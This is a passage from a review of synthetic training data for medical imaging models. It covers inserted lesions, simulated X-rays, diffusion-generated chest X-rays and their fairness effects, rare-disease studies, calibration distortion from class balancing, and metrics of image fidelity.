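| False alarms per scan | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.79 |

Training on synthetic bleeds alone did fairly well for a method that needs labelled bleeds only to set the sizes and contrasts of the synthetic ones. But the resulting network wrongly flagged 18 of the 26 patients without microbleeds, compared with 11 for the network trained on real bleeds.

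With the synthetic scans added to the real ones, the network found 150 bleeds instead of 146, but it also raised 93 false alarms instead of 59. It did no better on the smallest bleeds. Lowering the original network's threshold might also have found a few more bleeds, and the study doesn't compare the networks at equal numbers of false alarms.

The gap between training on real and synthetic data was widest for the largest bleeds. The generator made no bleeds wider than 6 mm, while the real ones measured up to 10 mm, and its smooth ellipsoids may imitate large bleeds less well than small ones. Some of the gap is probably due to chance, because a network trained on only 40 of the synthetic scans found 88.2% of the largest bleeds.

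Adding more synthetic scans didn't close the overall gap. Sensitivity was 73.7% with 20 synthetic scans, 75.4% with 40 and 74.9% with 75. A network trained on only 20 real scans with microbleeds reached 80.7%, so a hospital that can label 20 such scans would do better to start with those.

The choice of network made a much bigger difference. The team repeated the experiment with nnU-Net, a widely used program that configures its own network and training for each dataset. Trained on real bleeds, it found 86.0% of bleeds with 0.50 false alarms per scan, the best result in the study. Trained on synthetic bleeds, it found 26.9%, with 0.19 false alarms per scan. The two programs differ in size, image processing and training, so Hsu and colleagues don't identify the cause. nnU-Net may have learned some trait of the synthetic bleeds too precisely. At a weight of 0.95, for example, the centre of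 an inserted bleed keeps only 5% of the original texture, so it is almost perfectly smooth. The low number of false alarms fits this explanation, because a network tuned to a very specific pattern would flag few things of any kind.

Detectors trained on synthetic microbleeds have had a problem with false alarms from the start. According to Hsu and colleagues, an earlier detector raised about nine per scan. To reduce these, *CenSynCMB* (2026) inserts artificial look-alikes, such as vessels and spots of calcium, and labels them as harmless. This seems a sensible use of insertion because it makes the healthy cases difficult too. If developers insert only disease, the model may learn to flag anything dark and round.

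### Generated tumours

Early tumour generators were not good enough to replace real data. *Decoupling Shape and Density for Liver Lesion Synthesis* (2021) inserted generated lesions into healthy liver CT slices. A model trained on them scored 40.1% on F1 (the same as Dice for outlines), compared with 60.0% for a model trained on real lesions. The score fell to 34.1% when the generator received each lesion's shape but not its range of densities. Synthetic lesions were more useful when added to real data. In *Free-form Lesion Synthesis Using a Partial Convolution Generative Adversarial Network* (2022), they raised Dice for liver lesions from 67.3% to 71.4%.

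Diffusion models can generate types of lesion they never trained on. *LesionDiffusion* (2025) generated brain bleeds on CT with a model trained on neither brain CT nor bleeds. An nnU-Net trained on these synthetic bleeds and then fine-tuned on real ones outlined bleeds 15% better than one trained only on real bleeds, and 5% better than one that used DiffTumor, an earlier diffusion-based generator. The dataset had only 100 scans, 20 of them for testing, so the smaller difference in particular could be chance. The fine-tuning and test scans also came from the same collection, so this was not an external test.

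Dice is also a poor measure of how well a model finds small lesions, as the example of the missed second tumour showed. A more relevant test would report how many small lesions the model found and how many false alarms it raised. *MATS* (2026), a newer tumour generator, at least reports Dice separately by features such as the tumour's density and blood supply.

Most of these generators produce tumours without checking whether they are difficult for a model. Lesion Lab, the method in *Enhancing Lesion Segmentation* (2026), partly addresses this by using large pretrained models to score each synthetic lesion for quality and hardness. It discards the poor ones and prioritises the hard ones. In tests on three public datasets, it outperformed earlier methods of adding synthetic lesions.

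But a lesion that is hard for a pretrained model may be easy for the diagnostic model a hospital uses, and vice versa. A developer could target a particular model's misses by inserting lesions with a range of sizes and contrasts, running the model on them, and adding more of the kinds it misses. This would also give a monitor labelled examples of the model's errors. The method would work best if the developer can set the lesions' contrast directly. The developer would still need real missed cases to check whether the model misses real lesions for the same reasons.

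### Simulated X-rays and mammograms

The best evidence that simulation can match real training data comes from X-rays of bones. In *Synthetic data accelerates the development of generalizable learning-based algorithms*, Gao, Killeen and colleagues (2023) present SyntheX, which simulates X-rays from CT scans of real people. They took 366 hip X-rays of six cadavers, worked out the position of the X-ray machine for each, and simulated the same view from the cadaver's CT scan, so every real image had a synthetic counterpart with the same anatomy and labels.

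The team then trained networks to find 14 landmarks on the hips and pelvis and tested them on real X-rays of a cadaver left out of the training data. When training included strong random changes to the images' appearance, the average error was 6.46 mm with real training images and 6.44 mm with realistic simulations, counting only landmarks that the network was confident about. With milder changes, the error was slightly higher for realistic simulations (7.59 mm) than for real images (6.90 mm).

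More exact physics barely improved a monitor for head movement in MRI, but here it mattered. Training on a crude simulation gave an error of 10.50 mm. Gao and colleagues explain that the crude simulation shows bone with too little contrast, and that strong random changes hide the bone even more. A simulation can apparently leave out a lot as long as it preserves the feature the network needs.

Simulation also made it easier to produce more images. Training on 10,000 synthetic X-rays made from 20 CT scans reduced the error to 5.95 mm, though this improvement over training on real X-rays could be due to chance. The Dice score for the bone outlines rose significantly, from 0.79 to 0.86. The network did about as well on 60 images of a seventh cadaver taken with another manufacturer's machine, with an error of 6.16 mm.

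Hip bones are large and bright, so this result is weak evidence about faint disease. The team's test on lung damage from Covid is more relevant. They simulated chest X-rays from patients' CT scans and projected the lesions' outlines onto the simulated images. This method is attractive for subtle disease because the CT scan supplies an outline even where the X-ray barely shows the lesion. But on 2,951 real X-rays, accuracy was 85.0% after training on simulated images and 94.0% after training on real ones.

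Gao and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because the CT scans came from different patients and different experts had marked the lesions. They also describe sensitivity and specificity as similar for the two kinds of training. But accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so its nine-point fall is hard to reconcile with that description. The Covid result doesn't support the paper's general claim that synthetic training performs as well as real training.

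Simulated mammograms have also had mixed results. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Synthetic Medical Images*, Koukoutegos, Sizikova and colleagues (2026) used M-SYNTH, a public set made with the FDA's breast simulator, and 105 real mammograms showing lesions. They replaced real images with synthetic ones in varying proportions, and also removed real images without replacing them. For each mixture, they measured how much the Dice score varied between training runs and between patients. They concluded that the effect of synthetic images depends on the context, that finding the best proportion needs more work, and that some difficult cases stayed difficult.

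The choice of synthetic cases may explain that last finding. All 1,200 simulated breasts were fatty and imaged at the full X-ray dose, and the lesions all had the same size (5 mm) and density. Fatty breasts have little of the dense glandular tissue that usually hides a tumour on a mammogram. The team list the narrow range of sizes and densities as a limitation, along with the visible differences between simulated and real images.

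A developer could easily choose harder settings. For example, cutting the dose to a fifth makes the noise $\sqrt{5}$ times larger relative to the signal, which lowers a lesion's detectability from 5 to about 2.2. It would be worth repeating the experiment with small lesions in dense breasts before concluding that simulation can't help with the persistent cases.

### What the inserted lesion leaves out

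Many real lesions fade gradually into the tissue around them, which makes them harder to detect. If the 25-pixel lesion with a contrast of 10 had the same total brightness spread over 100 pixels, its contrast would fall to 2.5 and its detectability from 2.5 to 1.25. A developer who matches the total brightness of real lesions but gives the synthetic ones sharp edges will therefore make them too easy to detect. *Synthetic Data for Robust Stroke Segmentation* (2024) addresses this by varying the brightness across each synthetic stroke, partly to imitate the threatened tissue that can surround the dead core.

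*Annotation-free deep learning for detection and segmentation of fetal germinal matrix-intraventricular hemorrhage* (2026) simulates bleeding in fetal brains using its usual location and its dark appearance on T2 scans. Bleeds also change with time, but the simulation doesn't model the age of the blood, the size of the bleed or the response of the surrounding tissue. The resulting detector had a Dice score of only about 0.51 to 0.56 on real bleeds. That was still better than a conventionally trained model, though that model had just 18 cases to learn from. For a condition this rare, a rough simulation may be the best available option. Roberts and colleagues mention another generator, by Cao, Dash and others (2026), that draws brain haemorrhages by rule and needs no real examples.

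Effects on nearby tissue are a bigger problem for tumours than for microbleeds. Hsu and colleagues note that microbleeds barely disturb the anatomy around them, and warn that their results may not apply to more complex disease. A tumour can push tissue aside or cause swelling, and a program that alters only the tumour's own pixels reproduces neither effect. PathoDraw moves the surrounding tissue for 80% of its local masses, 40% of its stroke-like lesions and 20% of its white matter lesions, but it chooses these movements at random rather than calculating them from the mechanics of a growing tumour.

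Some early signs appear away from the lesion. A small pancreatic tumour can block the pancreatic duct, and the widened duct upstream may be easier to see than the tumour. If a developer inserts tumours into scans of healthy pancreases, the duct looks normal in every scan. A model trained only on these scans gets no examples linking a widened duct to a tumour, and may even learn to treat a normal duct as compatible with any tumour. Scans that patients happened to have before their cancer was diagnosed do show such signs, but these scans are among the scarcest.

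## Fully generated images for rare diseases and under-represented patients

A generator that produces the whole scan can in principle show the widened duct as well as the pancreatic tumour, because it learns from complete scans of real patients. It can also produce scans of different kinds of patients, so a hospital with few X-rays of Asian women can generate thousands more. But the developer loses the exact control that insertion offers. The only label for a generated lesion is the description the developer requested, which the generator may not have followed.

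### How a description steers the image

To save computation, most current diffusion models compress each scan into a smaller grid of numbers and work on that. During training, a program mixes the compressed scan $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ counts the noising steps, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 (nearly all scan) to almost 0 (nearly all noise). The network receives the mixture, the step number and a condition $c$, which is a description of the scan in numerical form. It has to predict the noise, and training reduces its average squared error:

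$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

Suppose one number in the grid is 0.8, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64 and the noise is -0.5. The mixture is then $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times (-0.5) = 0.34$. If the network predicts noise of -0.4, its squared error is 0.01, and its estimate of the clean value is $(0.34 + 0.24)/0.8 = 0.725$. To make a new scan, the network repeats this estimate many times, leaving a little less noise each time.

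The condition steers the result because it helps the network predict which parts of an image are noise. A pale patch at the bottom of a noisy chest X-ray might be noise or fluid around the lung. If the description mentions fluid, the network learns to treat less of the patch as noise. When it later generates an image from pure noise with the same description, it tends to produce a similar patch. The condition can be free text or a simple code for a diagnosis, sex or hospital.

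Developers usually strengthen the effect with a technique called classifier-free guidance. The network predicts the noise twice, with and without the condition, and the program exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

If the prediction is 0.2 without the condition and 0.3 with it, and $w$ is 4, the program uses 0.6. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) write in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* that guidance makes images more "canonical" examples of their label. That makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes borderline cases rarer, and many hard cases are borderline.

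### Mixing real and synthetic images

The simplest way to use generated images is to train on them alone, but developers can also mix them with real ones. Ktena and colleagues at Google DeepMind tuned the mixing ratio on validation images. The best ratio was half synthetic for microscope slides of lymph nodes, three-quarters synthetic for photographs of skin disease and entirely synthetic for chest X-rays. A ratio that works for one kind of image may be wrong for another.

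For chest X-rays, they trained the generator and the diagnostic model on 201,055 images from Stanford and tested externally on 17,723 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Average AUROC for five conditions was 5.2% higher than after training on real images, and the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%.

On slides from an unseen hospital, training with both synthetic images and random colour changes improved accuracy by 48.5% over training with neither. The improvement over training with random colour changes alone was only 3.2%, so most of the gain came from the colour changes.

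For skin disease, the team limited the training set to at most 100 images of one sex. Adding synthetic images raised sensitivity to three skin cancers by 63.5% on a set of Australian patients, in which that sex was the larger group. However, the generator had also trained on unlabelled images from the Australian set, so this was not an external test.

### RoentGen-v2

A third recipe trains the diagnostic model on synthetic images first and then fine-tunes it on real ones. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) compared all three recipes on chest X-rays. Its generator, RoentGen-v2, is the general image generator Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on about 66,000 X-rays from a Boston hospital. Each prompt contained the patient's age, ethnicity and sex, followed by the radiologist's summary of the findings.

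To balance the synthetic set, the team rewrote each real summary for both sexes and four ethnic groups, keeping the age within five years of the original. Classifiers then checked whether each image matched the requested sex, ethnicity and age. The team retried failures up to three times and ended up with 565,154 images from 623,712 prompts.

Almost all the failures came from prompts for Asian patients. The prompts covered the four ethnic groups equally, so the published totals imply that 37% of the prompts for Asian patients failed, compared with less than 0.2% for each of the other groups. Asian patients were also the smallest group in the real training data, with 2,452 X-rays, so the generator was least reliable for the patients who most needed extra images. The check may also have reduced the variety within each group, because it kept only images in which a classifier could recognise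 the patient's ethnicity.

The table shows AUROC averaged over seven findings and a "no finding" label. The real-only, synthetic-only and mixed networks started from weights trained on everyday photographs, while the network for the third recipe started from scratch.

| Test set | Real only | Synthetic only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (home) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
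| Stanford | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| Alicante, Spain | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Hanoi, Vietnam | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing in half a million synthetic images gave no gain at the home hospital or in Hanoi. It did help at the other three hospitals, though the benefit levelled off at about 300,000 synthetic images. Training on synthetic images and then on real ones was at least as good as every other recipe on every test set, and it was the only one that helped in Hanoi. Averaged over the five sets, AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.744. (The abstract calls this a 6.5% increase in accuracy, but it is a relative increase in AUROC.)

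The order probably matters because only about one image in ten in the mixed set was real, so the network learned mostly from generated images, including any systematic faults in them. Fine-tuning on real images at the end can help the network unlearn those faults.

Moroianu and colleagues also found that a network pre-trained on synthetic X-rays needed fewer than 10,000 real ones to match a network trained on all 66,000. This could help a small hospital that borrows someone else's generator. It doesn't reduce the total number of real X-rays needed, because RoentGen-v2 was itself trained on all 66,000 and their reports.

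The study lacks a comparison with pre-training on real chest X-rays, which a developer would want. Researchers have access to several hundred thousand of these images, including the sets used here for testing, and pre-training on some of them might work as well or better.

### Who benefited

The RoentGen-v2 team also divided patients by sex and ethnicity and by sex and age. Training on synthetic and then real images improved AUROC for every group except Asian women in Boston, for whom it did not change significantly. That group is small, so the result may be due to chance, but it is consistent with the generator's trouble with Asian patients.

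The next table shows the difference between the best and worst groups. The missed-disease rate is the share of patients with a finding whom the model labels "no finding".

| Test set and grouping | AUROC gap, real only | AUROC gap, synthetic then real | Missed-disease gap, real only | Missed-disease gap, synthetic then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, ethnicity | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.260 | 0.210 |
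| Stanford, ethnicity | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.123 | 0.099 |
| Boston, age | 0.110 | 0.104 | 0.614 | 0.519 |
| Stanford, age | 0.114 | 0.085 | 0.434 | 0.346 |
| NIH, age | 0.210 | 0.168 | 0.349 | 0.269 |
| Alicante, age | 0.295 | 0.315 | 0.603 | 0.490 |

The evidence on AUROC gaps is weak. The gap widened in Alicante and stayed the same between ethnic groups in Boston, and the before-and-after confidence intervals overlap in every comparison. The missed-disease gap narrowed in every comparison, and for age groups at Stanford and in Alicante the intervals don't overlap. But the remaining gaps are very large. In Alicante, the model still missed disease 49 percentage points more often in the worst group than in the best.

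None of these experiments tested rare diseases. Each finding was as frequent in RoentGen-v2's synthetic set as in the real one, and the test covered common findings such as an enlarged heart. Moroianu and colleagues suggest generating extra images of rare conditions as future work.

Newer generators have improved slightly on RoentGen-v2. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) presents one that aims to handle combinations of patient attributes better. Classifiers trained only on its images had an AUROC of 0.796 in Boston and 0.736 at Stanford, compared with 0.785 and 0.728 for those trained only on RoentGen-v2's images. The advantage usually remained after fine-tuning on real X-rays. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) describes a generator trained on 960,000 X-rays with reports. It can place a finding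 inside a box or outline that the developer draws, which restores some of the control that inserted lesions offer.

### A general-purpose generator

Developers may be able to use a general-purpose image generator instead of a medical one. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Google's Nano Banana to generate 150 healthy and 150 diseased images for each of three tasks. They trained models on 220 of the 300 images for each task and tested them on images from real patients. For pneumonia and kidney stones, they compared these models with the same networks trained on similarly small sets of real images. For retinal detachment, where the light-sensitive layer peels off the back of the eye, they compared their model with VisionFM, a large eye-imaging model fine-tuned on real photographs.

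| Task and real test set | AUROC, synthetic training | AUROC, real training |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, set including children | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| Pneumonia, RSNA set | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Kidney stones on CT | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Retinal detachment, public set | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Retinal detachment, private set | 0.663 | 0.628 |

Peng and colleagues call training on synthetic and real images comparable because none of the differences was statistically significant. That goes too far for pneumonia and kidney stones, where models trained on synthetic images scored lower on all three test sets. The interval for kidney stones runs from 0.600 to 0.823, so the test could easily have missed a real difference, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the study to show equivalence. Images from a generator with no special medical design still came impressively close to matching a small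 set of real scans. But a developer with thousands of real X-rays would be comparing the synthetic images with a much better training set than 220 real X-rays.

The synthetic test images were far too easy. The pneumonia model had an AUROC of 0.994 on held-out images from Nano Banana, but its AUROC on real images was 0.12 lower for the RSNA set and 0.20 lower for the set that includes children. Age may explain part of the larger drop, since the generated patients were adults.

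Cropping the images also affected the scores. Nano Banana's X-rays had a watermark and often showed too much of the body below the chest, so the team cut off the bottom 30% of each picture for the scores in the table. Without cropping, AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.643 on the set that includes children, but only from 0.877 to 0.865 on the RSNA set.

The framing is a more likely cause than the watermark. Healthy and diseased images both carried the watermark, so it alone could not distinguish them. In the retinal task, where the watermark lay outside the picture of the eye, cropping made no significant difference.

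### Two tests of the same retinal model

The retinal results are a good reason not to rely on a single external test. The same model scored 0.963 on the public set and 0.663 on the private one. VisionFM's score fell by a similar amount, so the private photographs were probably harder for any model. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that Nano Banana may also have been trained on public medical images, possibly including the test set.

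The private set's 141 images included only 30 real cases of retinal detachment. The paper gives an interval of 0.627 to 0.698 for the AUROC for detachment, but a standard formula for 30 diseased and 111 healthy images gives roughly 0.55 to 0.78. Even the top of that range is far below 0.963, so the drop is real, although its size is uncertain. The prompts had asked for mild detachments, yet the model distinguished them from healthy eyes almost perfectly on synthetic images, so asking a generator for mild disease doesn't guarantee a difficult image.

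### Adding images for smaller groups

Peng and colleagues also used Nano Banana to fill gaps in a real dataset. Their model estimated a person's age group from ultrasound images of the carotid artery in the neck. Most people in the dataset were aged 45 to 59, so the team added 120 synthetic images of people aged 40 to 44 and 120 of people aged 60 to 75. AUROC rose from 0.748 to 0.777 for the younger group and from 0.790 to 0.814 for the older group. The uncertainty intervals overlap, and 240 images are a small addition to a training set of 7,132, so some of the gain may be chance.

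To check whether the extra images helped only by making the training set larger, Peng and colleagues replaced 240 real images from the two groups with 240 synthetic ones. Average AUROC was 0.729, against 0.719 with real images only. AUROC was 0.743 for the younger group, slightly below its original score, and 0.823 for the older group. They take this as evidence that the synthetic images contain useful information about age.

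This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the swap left about nine-tenths of each group's real images in place. The scores might not have dropped even if the synthetic images were useless. Removing the 240 real images without replacing them would have tested this directly.

An experiment on body mass index (BMI) gives another reason for caution. Synthetic ultrasound images of lighter people reduced the model's average error from 1.85 to 1.80 BMI points. But when an expert tried to pick the image with the higher BMI from pairs of generated images, 52.9% of the choices were right, about the same as guessing. The expert could not decide on another third of the pairs. If the images don't show the attribute in their prompts, the model may have improved for an unrelated reason.

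Editing real scans gives tighter control than generating whole images. Peng and colleagues used Nano Banana to add a small calcified spot, usually a harmless scar, to 100 healthy chest X-rays. A pneumonia model's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.957 as its outputs for healthy patients moved towards pneumonia. They used the edits only for testing, but a developer could also train a monitor on the edits that change a model's answer, since each has an unedited original for comparison.

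### Rare diseases and the number of real cases

Generated images of rare diseases have produced some large reported gains, but the number of real patients behind them varies enormously.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training*, generate endoscopy pictures of a rare bowel or stomach condition from a single photograph. They first train a diffusion model on common conditions. Then they freeze the network and use the same denoising error as before to adjust only the conditioning input $c$, a list of numbers, until the network can reconstruct the rare photograph. They vary the generated pictures by combining those numbers with descriptions of shape, colour and location.

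One study tested classifiers on four rare conditions. Average precision was 0.708 with its generated images, compared with 0.612 for the next best method. When false alarms were limited to 20% of the other images, the classifier detected 98.8% of the rare lesions.

These figures are probably based on very few patients. In a companion test with trainee doctors, each doctor's detection rate was a multiple of 25%, which implies four real cases of each condition. The classifier's detection rates are consistent with a similarly small number of cases. Even if a model finds all four, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 40%.

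Haberl, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, had far more cases. They trained a generative adversarial network, rather than a diffusion model, on scans from 9,170 patients in Vienna. It generated bone scans, which are made with a radioactive tracer, showing either cancer that has spread to bone or cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. The team used these images to expand a set of 181 real scans from Brescia, Italy.

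For amyloidosis, the tests included 103 real patients in Florence and 137 later patients in Vienna. The Portuguese and Chinese test sets had no amyloidosis patients. AUROC rose by an average of 5 percentage points with synthetic images, but it was already 0.968 in Florence and 0.978 in Vienna without them. Those two hospitals had so little room for improvement that most of the gain must have come from the internal test in Brescia.

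For bone metastases, the gain was 33 points. The Brescia set had only 11 patients with metastases, and a model trained on it often performed close to chance. Adding about 9,000 synthetic scans made the model useful at every hospital, including on 260 real cases in China. This is strong evidence that generated images can help a hospital with few cases. But the generator was trained on 1,055 patients with metastases in Vienna, so the synthetic scans relied on data that a large hospital already had.

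In *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, Eckardt, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used bone marrow images from 51 patients with acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a fast-moving blood cancer that is rare even at a large centre. They replaced real training images with synthetic ones in steps of 10%. When all the training images were synthetic, AUROC for separating patients from healthy donors stayed at 0.99, but sensitivity fell from 93% to 85%, which matches a drop from 57 to 52 of 61 test images. The fall may be chance, because sensitivity also went up and down at the steps in between.

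With synthetic images added to all the real ones, accuracy rose from 94.2% to 97.1%, but sensitivity rose by only about one image in 61. The paper describes training the generator on all 51 patients, so the synthetic images may also have contained information about the patients used to test the classifier.

*CytoDiff* (Carreras Boada, Umer and Marr, 2025) reports the largest gain, but it is also the least informative. Adding 5,000 synthetic images for each of 15 types of white blood cell raised a classifier's accuracy from 27% to 78%. Some types had as few as 16 real images, which would have left three or four for each test, so the team added synthetic images to the test sets too. A model trained on a generator's images naturally does well on more of them, a bias the team acknowledges, so the gain is weak evidence that the classifier improved on real cells.

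| Condition | Real cases available to the generator | Real cases in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Four rare gut conditions | 1 image each | Probably about 4 of each |
| Bone metastases | 1,055 patients | 387 patients in three outside hospitals |
| Cardiac amyloidosis | 142 patients | 103 patients in one outside hospital |
| Promyelocytic leukaemia | 51 patients | About 10 of the same 51 at a time |
| Rarest white blood cells | Up to 16 images | 3 or 4 images at a time |

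The convincing tests are in the rows where the generator trained on more than a hundred cases. When a condition has only a handful of cases, the shortage limits the generator and also leaves too few to test whether it worked.

### Why a balanced training set exaggerates risk

Developers who generate images of a rare disease often make enough to equal the number of healthy images, which can change what the model's output means. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased scans gives a patient a 0.90 probability of disease. In that training set, scans like this one were nine times as common among diseased patients as among healthy ones.

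Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 patients and 100 of them have the disease. If scans like this come from 9% of diseased patients and 1% of healthy ones, the hospital will see 9 such scans from diseased patients and 99 from healthy ones. The true risk for a patient with such a scan is 9 in 108, or about 0.08.

The general rule uses odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. If $p$ is the model's output, $\pi$ is the prevalence in training and $\pi'$ is the prevalence in the hospital, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

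$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

For the example, this gives odds of $9 \times 1/99 = 1/11$ and a probability of 1/12. An output of 0.50 from the same model corresponds to a true risk of 1%. A doctor who wanted to act on any risk above 10% would need to use an output threshold of about 0.92.

AUROC can't reveal the problem because the correction leaves the order of the patients unchanged. To detect it, a researcher has to check calibration by comparing predicted risks with how often disease occurs. Peng and colleagues did this and found mixed results, but their synthetic-trained models tended to overestimate risk on several test sets. One likely reason is that half of the synthetic eyes had a detached retina, compared with 11% of those in the public test set.

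van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the distortion in simpler models that predict disease from a few numbers per patient. They balanced the training data in three ways, one of which creates synthetic patients by interpolating between real ones. At a prevalence of 1%, balancing raised the logarithm of the predicted odds by 4.5 or more. The formula predicts 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99.

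Balancing did not improve AUROC either. In data on ovarian tumours, it raised sensitivity from about 30% to around 70%, but so did lowering the threshold of a model trained on the original data. These results may understate the benefit of generated images, because interpolated patients add no outside information, while a generator that has learned from other scans might. Balancing with generated images should still distort risk estimates, since the distortion comes from the change in prevalence, not the type of model.

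This error in predicted risk is easy to correct if nothing else differs between the training set and the hospital. In the simulations, shifting every patient's log-odds by the same amount made average predicted risk match the actual rate again. Generated images usually introduce other differences. If the synthetic disease looks more obvious than the real disease, the model will be too confident about some patients and not confident enough about others, and no single shift can correct both errors.

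The hospital also needs real cases to estimate the shift. With 5 cases in 10,000 scans, the standard error of that estimate is at least 0.45, so predicted risks could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5.

Ktena's and Moroianu's teams largely avoided the problem by keeping each disease as common as it was in the real data. But Moroianu's team also rewrote each report for every ethnic group, which gave all the groups nearly the same mix of diseases. If a disease is actually less common in one group, a model trained only on the resulting images would tend to overestimate that group's risk. Fine-tuning on real X-rays should correct some of this, but the team didn't report calibration.

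A hospital that only needs to decide which scans to flag doesn't have to rely on the model's predicted risks. It can run the model on its own healthy scans, which are plentiful, and set the threshold at the output that 5% of them exceed. This controls the false alarm rate, but the hospital still needs real cases of the disease to measure how many the model detects.

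## How faithful the synthetic images are

Developers who lack real cases for testing often judge the synthetic images instead. They can check whether an image looks real, whether its anatomy and physics are right, and whether it shows the sign named in its label. An image can do well on one check and badly on another.

*Simultaneous Dual-View Mammogram Synthesis Using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) describes a generator that produces both standard views of a breast at once. A non-expert judged 94% of 500 synthetic pairs anatomically consistent. But the team's measurements of how well the two views matched differed statistically from those for 2,500 real pairs.

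Simulated scans can have the opposite problem. *Beyond Fidelity* compares 1,000 simulated head CT scans with 1,800 real ones. The simulated scans were made from one detailed digital head with varied arteries and a physical model of the scanner. Although the simulation follows the physics closely, the brightness of the two sets barely overlapped, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The real scans came from several manufacturers' machines at many settings, and the simulated ones covered only a small part of that range.

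The label is the hardest of the three to check. When Peng and colleagues generated ultrasound images of lighter and heavier people, their expert could not tell which was which. A biopsy or a later scan can show whether a real scan's label is right, but a generated tumour has no patient to follow up. Jin, Sinha and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Ethical Medical Image Synthesis* that synthetic images have no inherent grounding in real medical phenomena. Developers can check labels automatically with a classifier, as the RoentGen-v2 team did for sex, ethnicity and age. But a classifier that checks disease labels is likely to accept the obvious cases and reject the subtle ones the developer wanted.

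### Asking radiologists to spot the fakes

*Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images. Only 50 included judgements by human readers, while 101 used an automated measure.

In a typical reader study, radiologists try to tell real images from generated ones. EMJ's *Radiologists Can Spot Fake Radiographs, But Not Always* describes one in which 17 radiologists from six countries read 154 X-rays, half of them generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before they knew the purpose of the study, 41% suspected some images were artificial. Once they knew, their accuracy was 75% for GPT-4o's X-rays and 70% for those from RoentGen, the predecessor of RoentGen-v2. On an even mix of real and fake images, a reader who recognised half and guessed the rest would also average 75%. The best AI models identified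 up to 85% of the synthetic X-rays. Clues included unusually smooth bones, near-perfect symmetry and uniform noise.

The result of a reader study depends partly on how the team displays the images. For *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms* (2022), two radiologists and a surgical oncologist judged 180 mammograms, half of them synthetic. The team shrank the images to at most 532 pixels high so that blur and a checkerboard pattern would not reveal which were synthetic. This makes sense for testing whether the anatomy is plausible, but a model that trains on larger versions of the same images is also exposed to the checkerboard pattern.

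Images can fool a reader and still be poor training data, because the reader judges them one at a time. A generator that produced the same convincing scan a thousand times would pass. In a less extreme case, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026, *M3-Score*) trained a diffusion model on brain MRI and found its slices difficult to distinguish from real ones by eye. Yet only 38% of real slices had a generated slice nearby, meaning no further away than the fifth-closest real slice. When a fresh set of real slices replaced the generated ones, the figure was 97%.

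Images that nobody would mistake for patient scans can also be useful. Dabrowski and colleagues trained a network on scans of fruit and a raw chicken, and it learned to reduce movement artefacts.

### The Fréchet distance and its blind spot

Automated measures compare whole sets of images. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes every image through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects in everyday photographs, which turns the image into a list of features. It then compares the features' means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ (how much they vary, separately and together) in the real set with those in the synthetic set, marked here with a tilde:

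$$\lVert\mu-\tilde\mu\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma + \mathrm{tr}\,\tilde\Sigma - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\sqrt{\Sigma\tilde\Sigma}$$

A lower distance means a closer match. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

$$(\mu-\tilde\mu)^2+(\sigma-\tilde\sigma)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose ordinary cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while 1% of real cases have a rare disease that moves their mean to 3. A generator reproduces the ordinary cases perfectly and omits the rare ones. The real set as a whole has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of about 1.044, so the distance is $0.03^2 + 0.044^2$, or about 0.003.

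Suppose another generator includes the rare disease in the right proportion but makes every image slightly too bright, which shifts the feature by 0.1. Its distance is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. A developer who chose the generator with the lower distance would choose the one that left out the disease.

The Fréchet distance can be zero for two sets that differ, because its formula uses only their means and covariances. Tam and Engelhardt (2025), in *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays*, compared a bell curve with distributions that have the same mean and covariance but many more extreme values, and the distance was zero in every case.

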